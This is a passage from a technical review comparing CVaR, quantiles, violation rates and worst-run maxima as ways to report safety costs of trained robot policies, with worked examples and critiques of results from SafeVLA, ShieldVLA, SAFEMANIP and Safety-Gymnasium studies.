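$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}\qquad\text{if}\quad \Pr(C>0)\le\alpha$$

The tail in this case contains every costly run, plus enough harmless ones to fill it, so the tail average equals the mean cost over all runs divided by α. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent result for rewards in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, under the heading "Rare failures make CVaR a mean". Their result applies when fewer than a fraction α of runs fall short of the highest possible return, and defining cost as that shortfall gives the formula above. They use it to identify cases where targeting the tail in a test has no advantage over targeting the mean.

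When policies incur a safety cost in at most a fraction α of runs, CVaR and the mean rank them the same way. For example, a policy with a safety cost of 100 in 6% of runs and one with a safety cost of 600 in 1% of runs both have a mean of 6 and a CVaR of 60 at α = 0.1. Critics object that the mean treats frequent minor harm and rare severe harm alike, but in this case CVaR does too.

How much CVaR adds to the mean depends on the policies being tested. The four vision-language-action policies for which Lyu and colleagues gave exact results had hard violations in 21% to 49% of episodes, so CVaR at α = 0.1 could provide information that the mean couldn't. It will add less as robots improve. Once fewer than a tenth of runs have any cost, a policy is tail-safe at α = 0.1 with a budget of 25 exactly when its mean cost is at most 2.5, and only a smaller α can make CVaR informative beyond the mean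 again.

### Choosing the tail mass

The axioms don't determine α. Rockafellar and Uryasev list 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 as the common choices in finance. Tetteh and Fleming use 0.1 throughout, while McCarthy and colleagues use 0.5 and 0.25. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a measure from how people handle risk in the same task, which would replace an arbitrary number with an observed preference. But people's attitudes to risk in driving may be a poor guide to what an owner should accept from a kitchen robot.

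The choice can determine which policy looks safer. Suppose one policy bumps into furniture in 20% of runs, at a cost of 40, and another crashes in 2% of runs, at a cost of 120.

| Summary | Frequent bumps | Rare crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 2.4 |
| CVaR at α = 0.25 | 32 | 9.6 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 40 | 24 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 40 | 48 |
| CVaR at α = 0.02 | 40 | 120 |

The order changes at α = 0.06. With a budget of 25, the policy with rare crashes is tail-safe at α = 0.1 but far from tail-safe at α = 0.05. A developer who sees the results before choosing α can therefore pick a value that favors the product, and a competitor can pick one that counts against it. Fixing α before the test prevents this, but publishing every episodic cost is better because readers can then calculate CVaR at any α.

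Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) prove that CVaR changes continuously with the chosen level, while the quantile can jump. For the drink-carrying robot's door-frame hazard, the quantile at level 1 − α jumps from 0 at α = 0.06 to 100 at any smaller α. CVaR rises smoothly from 60 at α = 0.1 to 100 at α = 0.06 and stays at 100 for smaller α.

Non-negative costs also limit how fast CVaR can grow as α shrinks. The worst 5% of runs can't contribute more total cost than the worst 10%, so halving α at most doubles CVaR. The policy with rare crashes reaches this limit when α falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The same reasoning helps readers compare papers that chose different values of α. McCarthy and colleagues' baseline had a CVaR of 31.0 at α = 0.25, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 must lie between 31.0 and 77.5.

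CVaR at any α averages the runs in the tail, so milder runs there can offset a very bad one. One remedy is to set limits at several values of α, as Rockafellar and Uryasev do in their 2002 optimisation method. An engineer could require a CVaR of at most 25 at α = 0.1 and at most 100 at α = 0.01. The policy with rare crashes meets the first limit but fails the second, with a CVaR of 120, while the policy with frequent bumps fails the first and meets the second. In a test of 100 rollouts, however, CVaR at α = 0.01 is the cost of the worst run, so the second limit relies on very little data.

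Small values of α also cause trouble in training. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that run a batch of episodes and improve the policy using only the worst fraction α, often between 0.01 and 0.05. With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, an update uses only 20 of them. One of the paper's tests is a guarded maze like the one in the first section. The guard appears in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal. In the worst 5% of episodes, the robot usually met the guard or never reached the goal, so the algorithm never learns from the runs that took the safe detour. Greenberg and colleagues avoid this by starting at α = 1 and lowering it gradually.

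### The CVaR inside a training algorithm

An algorithm can constrain a quantity called CVaR during training without controlling the CVaR of the finished policy's episodic costs. Keswani and colleagues' method, SL-SAC, uses two versions of CVaR. In the first, a neural network called a cost critic predicts quantiles of the future discounted cost for a given state and action. Averaging the predicted quantiles above level 1 − α gives a CVaR for that state and action. Training then rewards the policy for high expected return and penalizes it by λ times this CVaR.

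The second version sets the multiplier λ by storing the total costs of recent training episodes and using their CVaR instead of the mean in the usual update. With a budget of 25, α = 0.1 and a learning rate η, the change in λ is still −15η for policy A but is now +75η for policy B. Keswani and colleagues use realised costs here so that critic errors don't distort the multiplier.

The critic's CVaR can miss the tail even if its predictions are perfect. Suppose again that policy B's costly runs all come from a tenth of the scenes, and that the robot can see at the start which kind of scene it is in, so the future cost is certain. Leaving discounting aside, the critic's CVaR is 100 in the dangerous scenes and 0 in the others, and its average over starting states is 10, the same as the mean cost. The CVaR of B's complete runs is 100, and only the multiplier responds to this difference.

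Discounting widens the gap. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cost of 100 at step 500 adds only 0.66 to the critic's estimate at the first step. That cost has more weight in estimates made later in the run, but those estimates leave out the costs the robot has already incurred.

Risk assessments can also conflict within a single run. Suppose a robot has an even chance of finding a corridor crowded or clear. In a crowded corridor it always brushes against boxes, at a cost of 25. In a clear one it drives fast, with a 1% chance of a crash costing 250. Once the robot has seen the corridor, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 25 either way, exactly on budget. Before it looks, the worst tenth of runs consists of the crashes, which are 0.5% of all runs, and enough runs costing 25 to fill the tail. CVaR is therefore

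$$\frac{0.005\times 250+0.095\times 25}{0.1}=36.25$$

so the policy exceeds the budget from the start but meets it from every state that follows. Majumdar and Pavone call this a failure of *time consistency*. For robots that make decisions in sequence, they recommend nesting one-step risk assessments, starting from the end of the run and working backwards. This removes the conflict, but they acknowledge that the resulting number is harder to interpret than the risk of the total cost. The conflict matters less for someone evaluating a finished policy, who needs only the view from the start.

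The CVaR of recent training episodes is closer to what an evaluator measures, since it uses complete runs and undiscounted totals. But those runs come from a policy that is still changing and choosing its actions at random. Tetteh and Fleming describe the risk quantities used in training and evaluation as "related but not interchangeable", and note that SL-SAC's results on Safety-Gymnasium are mean costs. The mean/α ceiling still gives some information about the tail. On HalfCheetah, a running task, SL-SAC's reported mean cost is 0.00, so its tail must be close to zero as well. On the four-legged Ant, the mean is 3.57, so CVaR at α = 0.1 could be as high as 35.7, and could be above or below the budget of 25.

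## The case for quantiles, violation rates and the worst run

Many engineers would rather know how often a robot exceeds its safety limit than what its worst tenth of runs costs on average. A statement such as "at most 10% of runs cost more than 25" is easy to read, and a customer can check it by counting. Control engineers call this kind of requirement a *chance constraint*:

$$\Pr(C>d)\le\alpha$$

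A policy's exceedance rate is at most α exactly when its quantile at level 1 − α is no greater than the budget d, so checking either one gives the same result. With a budget of 25 and α = 0.1, the twenty rollouts from the first section fail, since 15% of them have a safety cost above 25 and their 90% quantile is 29.

Tail safety is stricter than the chance constraint. A policy that is tail-safe at α = 0.1 keeps at least 90% of its runs within budget, but the reverse doesn't hold. Policy B just satisfies the chance constraint, because exactly a tenth of its runs cost 100, but it is not tail-safe.

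### Evidence that only needs a yes or no

An exceedance rate depends only on whether each run went over the limit, so an evaluator can put an upper bound on it without knowing how bad the worst outcome could be. A distribution-free upper bound on the mean requires a known maximum cost, because a single unseen run with a safety cost of a million could greatly raise the mean. With a limit of 25, an exceedance rate would count that run the same as one with a cost of 26. Quantiles have the same advantage, since their bounds depend only on the order of the measured costs.

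Yes-or-no verdicts are also practical on physical robots, where forces may be hard to measure. Fan and colleagues labelled videos of a small robot arm, the SO-101, and found that 4 of the 26 runs that completed their task were unsafe (15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 34%). The sample is too small for a precise rate, but it shows that unsafe successes also occur outside simulation.

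Even a simulator may record whether a violation happened more reliably than how large it was. Fan and colleagues warn that the physics engine MuJoCo smooths out brief impacts, and that its peak forces are partly artefacts of the software. If an error turns a 500-newton impact into one of 900 newtons, the average and maximum forces change, but the number of runs above 200 newtons stays the same. An error can still change that number if the impact is close to 200 newtons.

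An exceedance rate is also the mean of a score that is 1 for a run over the limit and 0 otherwise. The sequential test that Snyder and colleagues developed for means therefore works on it. An operator can also average the rates of sites with equal numbers of runs to get the fleet's rate, which doesn't work for quantiles.

### Where the quantile jumps

Suppose some runs of a policy cost 100 and the rest cost nothing. The summaries respond very differently as the share of costly runs grows:

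| Share of runs costing 100 | Mean | 90% quantile | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 11% | 11 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

As the share of costly runs rises from 9% to 11%, the quantile jumps from its lowest possible value, 0, to its highest, 100, while CVaR rises only from 90 to 100. This jump makes the quantile unreliable in a test. Policy B has a costly run 10% of the time, which is exactly where the jump occurs, so a laboratory that runs it 100 times will report a quantile of 100 if it sees more than ten costly runs and 0 otherwise. Two laboratories that each run this test would report opposite results about 49% of the time.

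The exceedance rate shares the quantile's main weakness of not reflecting how bad the costliest runs are. If the 9% of costly runs cost 10,000 each instead of 100, neither measure would change, but CVaR would rise to 9,000.

The last row of the table shows an advantage of the exceedance rate. A policy with a safety cost of 100 in 40% of its runs is worse than one with that cost in 11%, but their quantiles, CVaRs and maxima are all 100. Once runs with that cost fill the tail, CVaR stays the same even if they become more frequent.

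### What counts as a violation

A violation rate depends heavily on where engineers set the limit. Fan and colleagues took safety limits from outside references, such as 200 newtons for contact force and 15 degrees for the tilt of a carried object, then rescored the same rollouts with six moderately different sets of limits. They measured how closely the policy rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged 0.84 across their safety measures but fell to 0.55 for the ranking by safety rate when they halved the force limits.

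A higher limit can even reverse a comparison. Fan and colleagues tested policies on the simulated benchmarks LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks). Robots completed the task but broke a safety rule in an average of 17.9% of LIBERO runs and 25.1% of RoboCasa-365 runs. Counting only violations at the top of the severity scale, such as contact forces of 400 newtons or more, lowers these figures to 7.1% for LIBERO and 4.5% for RoboCasa-365. Reporting both rates shows a difference in severity that neither shows alone.

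A violation rate is useless for comparing policies on some tasks. When robots moved an object from a drawer to a counter in RoboCasa-365, every successful run of every policy broke at least one rule. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the task requires the contact that counted as a violation or whether the rule should be relaxed.

### Longer tasks have higher rates

The violation rate also depends on how many chances a robot has to make a mistake. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks simulated rollouts against rules about timing and order. One rule requires a robot to hold an object steadily until release. Another forbids touching clean items after raw food until the robot has sanitised its gripper.

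Each policy ran 50 times on each of 50 kitchen tasks in RoboCasa-365. The share of runs that broke at least one rule rose from 12% on short, single-skill tasks to 60% on the longest. On LIBERO, which has no tasks in the longest group, the share stayed below 11%.

Longer runs alone could produce a rise this large. Suppose a robot has a 3% chance of breaking a rule each time it grasps, releases or does anything else that a rule covers. It would break at least one rule in about 11% of runs with four such events and 60% of runs with thirty, even though it handled every event equally well.

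To separate the two explanations, Huang and colleagues also divide the number of violations by the number of events at which a rule applied. This rate rose from about 0.03 on short tasks to 0.075 on long ones, so on long tasks the robots faced more of these events and were also more likely to break a rule at each one. An owner deciding whether to let a robot cook a whole meal needs the rate per run, which is the risk of letting it finish the job, while a developer looking for the cause of the violations needs the rate per event.

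A per-run violation rate also counts a run with a brief lapse the same as a run with repeated violations. In runs where a robot broke the RoboCasa-365 collision rule, it did so 3.1 to 4.5 times on average, depending on the policy. Episodic cost would include the repeats.

A robot can also lower its violation rate by attempting less. In an exploratory test, Huang and colleagues added a long list of safety instructions to one policy's prompt. Its violation rate fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, but its success rate fell much further, from 43.9% to 6.9%. A robot that stalls early never reaches the later steps where it could break a rule, so a low violation rate means little without the success rate.

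### Frequent violations and deep ones

Fan and colleagues report their severity index alongside these rates. Safe runs count as 0 in the index, so it equals the share of unsafe runs multiplied by the average depth of the worst violation in those runs. Readers can therefore recover the average depth from the published figures.

The table shows the results for four policies on RoboCasa-365. Each ran 900 times, from the same starting states as the others.

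| Policy | Successful runs | Successful but unsafe | All unsafe runs | Severity index | Average depth in unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 12.3% | 55.9% | 0.318 | 0.57 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 19.8% | 48.8% | 0.195 | 0.40 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 47.2% | 26.3% | 59.3% | 0.268 | 0.45 |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 24.0% | 46.9% | 0.222 | 0.47 |

Of the nine policies that Fan and colleagues tested on this benchmark, π0 had the lowest rate of unsafe successes but the highest severity index. A buyer who saw only the rate would choose π0 as the safest, even though it looks the most dangerous by severity.

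Much of this disagreement comes from which runs the rate includes. π0 completed its task in less than a third of runs, so it had few successes that could be unsafe. Most of its violations happened in failed runs. Across all its runs, 55.9% were unsafe, the second-highest share of the nine.

The comparison with GR00T N1.5 is fairer because it uses all the runs of both policies. GR00T N1.5 was unsafe 3.4 percentage points more often, but its violations were less severe on average. The difference in rates could be due to chance, even with 900 runs of each policy, so the clearer result is that two policies with similar violation rates can differ in severity.

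### When one run is enough

For some harms, any frequency above zero is unacceptable. A robot that presses a blade against someone's arm in one run out of 10,000 may have an excellent mean, quantile and CVaR, but its owner would still want to know about that run. Of the six summaries, only the maximum always shows the cost of the worst run in the test.

*VLSA* (2025) argues that training with penalties treats safety as a soft objective, which leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on a model's probabilistic outputs. It proposes enforcing explicit physical constraints while the robot is running, without retraining the policy. The maximum episode cost is a natural test for a system that is supposed to make violations impossible, since a single run over the limit disproves the claim without a confidence interval.

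A low maximum is much weaker evidence. The highest cost in a test is only a lower bound on the highest cost the policy could produce. If 1% of a policy's runs are disastrous, there is still a 13% chance that 200 rollouts will include none of them.

More rollouts can raise the maximum observed cost but never lower it. Suppose a policy's costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. The highest of 50 costs averages 45, the highest of 200 averages 59, and the highest of 10,000 averages 98. The policy's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 33 regardless of the number of rollouts.

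Maximum costs from unequal numbers of runs are not comparable. If one laboratory runs a policy 200 times and another runs the same policy 50 times, the first has an 80% chance of finding the higher maximum, leaving ties aside, so more thorough testing tends to make a policy look worse. To compare the results fairly, an analyst can draw many random sets of 50 from the 200 runs and average their maxima. This requires knowing the safety cost of each of the 200 runs.

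Which run is worst also depends on how engineers add up the cost. In the violating runs in Fan and colleagues' study, the contact force typically stayed above its limit for one control step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365, while a carried object stayed tilted for 24 to 57 steps. If every unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the run with the highest episodic cost is more likely to contain a tilted object than excessive contact force.

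### SafeVLA and the runs above 10

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) base part of their safety claim on the worst run. They started with SPOC, a vision-language-action policy for a mobile robot with an arm, and trained it with a Lagrange multiplier that responds to the mean cost. The robot works in computer-generated houses on three tasks. In Safety-ObjNav it finds an object, in Safety-PickUp it picks up an object already in view, and in Safety-Fetch it does both. A run lasts at most 600 steps.

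Five hazards add to the cost:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- disturbing fragile items near the target
- knocking down an object that was precariously balanced
- touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove

Each violation adds 1 to the safety cost. Corner collisions and contact with dangerous equipment count at every step where they happen, while the other three hazards count once, at the end of the sequence of steps that caused them.

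The main baseline is FLaRe, a method that trains the same starting model for task success alone. SafeVLA had much lower mean costs on all three tasks and slightly higher success rates:

| Task | Test scenes | SafeVLA mean cost | FLaRe mean cost | SafeVLA success | FLaRe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 200 | 1.85 | 12.36 | 86.5% | 82.2% |
| Safety-PickUp | 171 | 0.37 | 7.08 | 92.8% | 91.2% |
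| Safety-Fetch | 172 | 8.08 | 43.36 | 63.7% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as an 83.58% improvement in safety, which matches the fall in the sum of the three means from 62.8 to 10.3. Safety-Fetch contributes 69% of the FLaRe total, so the percentage mostly reflects that task.

The SafeVLA paper also plots a histogram of cost over individual runs, which few papers in this field do. From this, it concludes that SafeVLA reduces to zero the probability of a run having a cost above 10, and lowers the upper bound on cost to 1/35 of FLaRe's. The fraction comes from the costs marked on the plot, where FLaRe's worst run has a cost of 358, about 35 times the limit of 10.

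The histogram is not labelled with its task, but the task is most likely Safety-ObjNav. Zhang and colleagues also test whether cost is correlated with success, and their statistics imply about 189 runs. That is closer to the 200 scenes of Safety-ObjNav than to the 171 of Safety-PickUp, though Safety-PickUp is possible. Safety-Fetch is very unlikely because SafeVLA's mean cost there was about 8. With no run above 10, at least four fifths of the runs would need to have some cost, and most would have to be close to 10.

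If none of 200 runs has a safety cost above 10, the 95% upper limit on the probability of such a run is 1.5%. A policy that exceeded 10 that often would still have about a 5% chance of staying at or below 10 in all 200 runs. The limit is 1.6% for 189 runs and 1.7% for 171. An operator whose robots make 1,000 runs a day under the same conditions could therefore see up to 15 a day above 10, which would still be consistent with the test.

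The claim also does not hold under harder conditions. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours of walls, floors and other surfaces, SafeVLA's mean cost on Safety-Fetch rose to 15.3, so some runs must have had costs above 10.

The 1/35 figure is more reliable than most ratios of two maxima. Both policies ran on the same test set, so the sample sizes should be equal, and the result does not depend on one extreme run. FLaRe's worst failed run had a safety cost of 358 and its worst successful run had a safety cost of 326, so removing the worst run would only change the ratio to about 1/33.

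The two maxima also help to bound CVaR, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. If the histogram covers 200 Safety-ObjNav runs, FLaRe's two extreme runs account for more than a quarter of its total cost. Its worst 20 runs would then average at least 42, even if all the other runs cost the same, and at most 124, given its mean. SafeVLA's worst 20 can't average more than 10. The worst tenth of runs would therefore have cost at least four times as much under FLaRe. That is strong evidence that SafeVLA has a smaller tail in this test, though it doesn't establish a factor of 35.

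*ShieldVLA* later achieved a cumulative cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average across five benchmarks. This result also compares means, so it doesn't show whether runs with a cost above 10 became rarer.

The maximum cost can also be low even when robots cause the kind of harm that people most want to rule out. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues break down the mean cost by hazard. The total falls from 12.01 under FLaRe to 1.77 under SafeVLA. Tight corners make up 65% of FLaRe's cost, so its highest-cost runs were probably robots stuck against a wall. But the cost of touching dangerous equipment was higher under SafeVLA (0.065) than under FLaRe (0.020), though both were below the starting model's 0.218. If this analysis also used 200 runs, those means correspond to 4 unsafe contacts for FLaRe and 13 for SafeVLA. These counts are small, and several contacts may have come from the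 same run. Touching a lit stove once adds only 1 to a run's cost, far below the limit of 10, so engineers have to count such contacts separately to check that they never happen.

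## How large the tail is, and whether training can shrink it

Reporting the tail changes decisions only if some trained policies have a mean cost within budget but a tail that exceeds it. Tetteh and Fleming have the most direct evidence. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they calculated the mean and CVaR at α = 0.1 from the same 100 runs of each policy and compared both with the budget of 25. They also found that training could bring a dangerous tail within budget while the robot still did its job in most of the running and walking tasks they tried, but in none of the navigation tasks.

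### Five standard algorithms

The first experiment covers five algorithms that try to keep the mean cost within budget. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian use a multiplier, while CPO and FOCOPS build the limit into each policy update. A simple vehicle has to reach goals (PointGoal) or press the right buttons (PointButton) without entering hazards. A higher number in the task's name means a harder version. On PointGoal1, the better policies earn a return (total reward) of about 25, and a robot with a return near zero makes little progress.

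| Task | Algorithm | Training seeds | Return | Mean cost | CVaR | CVaR ÷ budget | Share of cost in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 73% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 42% |
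| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 89% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 45% |

The tails are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but in eight of the nine rows the mean is also over budget, so the mean alone would have been enough to reject those policies. The high costs of the three algorithms with high returns on PointGoal1 aren't confined to the tail. Without the worst tenth of their runs, the average cost would still be about 40.

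CPO is the exception. Its mean cost of 19 is within budget and the lowest of the five on PointGoal1, but its CVaR of 139 is the second highest. The worst tenth of runs account for nearly three quarters of its cost, and the rest average about 6. Its return is only 2.9, so few buyers would want this policy.

### A ratio above the limit

In a second experiment, Tetteh and Fleming compared their own algorithm, OQ-SAC, with SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on eight tasks. On PointPush1, where the vehicle has to push a box to a goal, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. They give the ratio of CVaR to mean as 10.2, which is impossible for exact figures because CVaR at α = 0.1 can't be more than ten times the mean.

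Rounding explains how a mean printed as 20 can accompany a CVaR printed as 204. Costs are nonnegative, so CVaR over the worst tenth of runs cannot exceed ten times the mean. The unrounded CVaR is at least 203.5, so the mean must be at least 20.35, and it can be at most 20.5 to round to 20. The worst tenth of runs therefore accounts for more than 99% of the cost, and the other runs average less than 0.2. CVaR is then almost exactly ten times the mean, so it adds little information.

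The experiment has 24 combinations of algorithm and task. In 14, the mean cost averaged over seeds is over budget. Of the ten that pass, two have an average CVaR over budget, both on PointPush1. Three more have an average CVaR within budget but at least one seed whose policy isn't tail-safe. These are OQ-SAC on Walker2d and PPO-Lagrangian on Hopper and Ant. So checking the tail changes the verdict in up to half of the combinations that pass on the mean. These counts come from a small set of simulated tasks, and each CVaR is estimated from ten runs per policy.

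### Four ways to tighten the constraint

Standard algorithms might leave large tails because they target the mean, so Tetteh and Fleming tested four families of stronger or tail-aware constraints on PointGoal1 and two of the four on PointButton1.

*Feasibility gating* trains a critic to predict the worst future violation. In its basic form, training maximises reward in states where the critic predicts no violation, and minimises the predicted violation everywhere else.

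*Budget as state* lets the robot observe how much of its budget is left. The unspent fraction z starts at 1 and changes at each step by

$$z_{t+1}=z_t-\frac{c_t}{d}$$

After a total cost of 10, a robot with a budget of 25 observes z = 0.6. Once z is negative, a penalty replaces the task reward.

*A tail-driven Lagrangian* keeps the usual penalty on predicted mean cost but sets the multiplier from the spread of costs over the last ten training episodes. One version uses the CVaR of those costs at α = 0.1, which for ten episodes is the cost of the worst one. Another uses their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.

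*A per-state quantile critic* predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost of each action, and training penalises the average of the highest ones.

None of them worked. As the constraints became stronger, return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero, while CVaR stayed above roughly 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where only the last two families were tested, return was near zero at every setting and CVaR was between 200 and 420. The study includes 38 training runs but only one seed per configuration.

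A robot that stops making progress on its task can still be dangerous, because if it stalls or circles inside a hazard, it incurs a safety cost at every remaining step. In rollouts of OQ-SAC policies, the navigation runs with the highest safety costs accumulated them over much of the episode, which fits this explanation. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty strong enough to keep it away from them also stops it from doing its task. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

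Feasibility gating has done better elsewhere. In *ShieldVLA*, replacing the gate with an ordinary penalty from the same critic cut the wheeled robot's rate of safe success from 54% to 33% and raised its mean cost from 6.90 to 7.80. One difference is that Tetteh and Fleming's critic learned from a yes-or-no record of violations, while the one in *ShieldVLA* learned from graded scores that worsen as the robot nears an obstacle. Replacing those scores with a yes-or-no collision signal cut the wheeled robot's success to 31%, although its mean cost also fell, to 2.80. On a household fetching task, however, the yes-or-no signal gave the higher success rate, 60% against 49%. Another difference is that *ShieldVLA* started from pretrained policies. It reports only mean costs, so we can't tell whether its gate controls the tail.

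### Where the tail did shrink

OQ-SAC adapts the method of McCarthy and colleagues. Three critics predict reward and another three predict 16 quantiles of future cost. Training penalises the average of the four highest cost quantiles (α = 0.25), a wider tail than the one in the evaluation. While collecting data, the robot nudges each action towards options for which the critics' predictions are promising but differ from one another. The finished policy does not use these nudges.

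The table gives return and CVaR for all eight tasks. The first four are the locomotion tasks, which limit speed.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2868 | 0 | 3255 | 597 | 3146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2656 | 0.9 | 2909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
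| Walker2d | 1617 | 10.7 | 1273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 | 5.5 | 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 | 7.0 | 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 | 4.0 | 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 | 0.6 | 396 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and on four of five for Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, it never exceeded the speed limit, and its return was about 9% lower than that of PPO-Lagrangian, which had a mean cost of 548. In navigation, none of the three algorithms came close to meeting the cost budget, and OQ-SAC never had the smallest tail.

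The large CVaRs on HalfCheetah came with high mean costs, because failures were frequent. Tetteh and Fleming ran one SAC-Lagrangian policy 200 times on that task, and 85 of the runs had a safety cost above 250.

The improvement also doesn't seem to depend on penalising the tail. When Tetteh and Fleming made OQ-SAC penalise the predicted mean cost (the average of all 16 quantiles), it was still tail-safe on every seed of HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its return on Hopper was higher than the full version's (1246 against 877). Tails were also safe when they kept the tail penalty and removed the exploratory nudges. They did not remove both at once, and every version used a fixed penalty strength chosen for each task, which may have mattered more than either component.

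Lower training budgets also helped the standard algorithms. With a training budget of 10 on HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian had a CVaR of 0 and a return of 1693. With a training budget of 5 on Hopper, both standard algorithms had a CVaR of 0, and PPO-Lagrangian's return was 1319. PPO-Lagrangian didn't produce a tail-safe policy on HalfCheetah at any of the three budgets. Each result comes from one seed, and Tetteh and Fleming picked the best budget after seeing the evaluation, so a fresh seed might do worse.

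They also tested WCSAC, an older algorithm that assumes future costs follow a normal distribution. At α = 0.1 it estimates CVaR as

$$\mu+1.755\,\sigma$$

where μ is the predicted mean and σ the predicted standard deviation. If this formula described complete runs of policy B, it would give 10 + 1.755 × 30, or about 63, instead of 100. WCSAC was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its Ant policies had a return of −683, so they were safe without doing the task. On Hopper its CVaR was 180. The normal approximation may not be the only cause, since WCSAC used a penalty strength of 5 on every task while OQ-SAC used 20 to 30 for locomotion.

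### Safe runs that also get the job done

Tetteh and Fleming propose that training can control the tail when a policy often produces runs that stay within budget and have high returns. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of 200 runs on HalfCheetah and 99.5% of 200 runs on Walker2d, with median returns above 2,900 in those runs. On PointGoal2, its within-budget runs had almost no return. On PointButton1, some within-budget runs had high returns, but only 7% of all runs were within budget.

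The pattern is partly true by definition. Tail safety requires at least 90% of runs to be within budget, so a tail-safe policy with a high return will nearly always have many safe, productive runs. Finding such runs after training doesn't explain why training succeeded. Tetteh and Fleming present the pattern as an association, not as a condition that guarantees control.

A more informative test varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and kept the algorithm and its settings the same:

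| Hazards | Return | Runs within budget | Return in those runs | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397 |

The robot did its job equally well with one, four and eight hazards, but the tail of safety cost grew as hazards were added. With eight hazards, a third of the runs were safe and earned full returns, so in some layouts the robot could evidently do its job safely. The test doesn't show whether a safe route existed in the rest.

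The two-hazard policy does not fit the pattern. Its return of −0.4 suggests that this training run failed and that the robot rarely met a hazard because it rarely went anywhere, though in a few runs it probably got stuck in one. With one seed per setting, nobody can separate bad luck in training from the effect of the hazards. No setting was tail-safe, so the test never reached the point where control becomes possible.

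The larger comparison has a similar weakness. The tasks with a controllable tail were all locomotion tasks with a speed limit, while the rest were all navigation tasks with hazards to avoid. A running robot can avoid all cost in any state by slowing down slightly, whereas a navigating robot needs a different route in each layout. This may explain why the tail was controllable only in the locomotion tasks, but the two groups also differ in their robots, rewards and observations.

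### Earlier robots trained to avoid bad outcomes

Researchers measured tails in learned robot policies well before this, though usually tails of task performance. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, studied GAIL, an algorithm that learns by imitating recorded expert behaviour. They defined cost as negative task reward, so a run had a high cost if the simulated robot performed badly, whether or not it did anything unsafe. In histograms of 250 runs on two tasks, the imitators' costs had heavier tails than the experts'.

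They then estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 from 50 runs on each of five tasks, which leaves five runs in the tail. GAIL had a worse CVaR than the expert on four tasks and a better one on Walker. On Hopper and Humanoid, the expert's CVaR was further from its own 90% quantile than GAIL's was, so the results for those two tasks don't show that GAIL had a longer tail relative to the rest of its distribution, only that its worst runs were worse. Adding a CVaR term to GAIL's objective improved the measured CVaR on all five tasks. On Hopper, it fell from −1,348 to −3,728 (lower is better).

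*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a small off-road car to drive fast while crashing less. Several critics predict the distribution of future reward, and the algorithm pools their predictions and maximises the CVaR of the pooled distribution. Even if only one critic predicts a rollover, the pooled distribution gets a bad tail and the car drives more cautiously. The car's speed limit also rises gradually as the critics' predictions become more certain.

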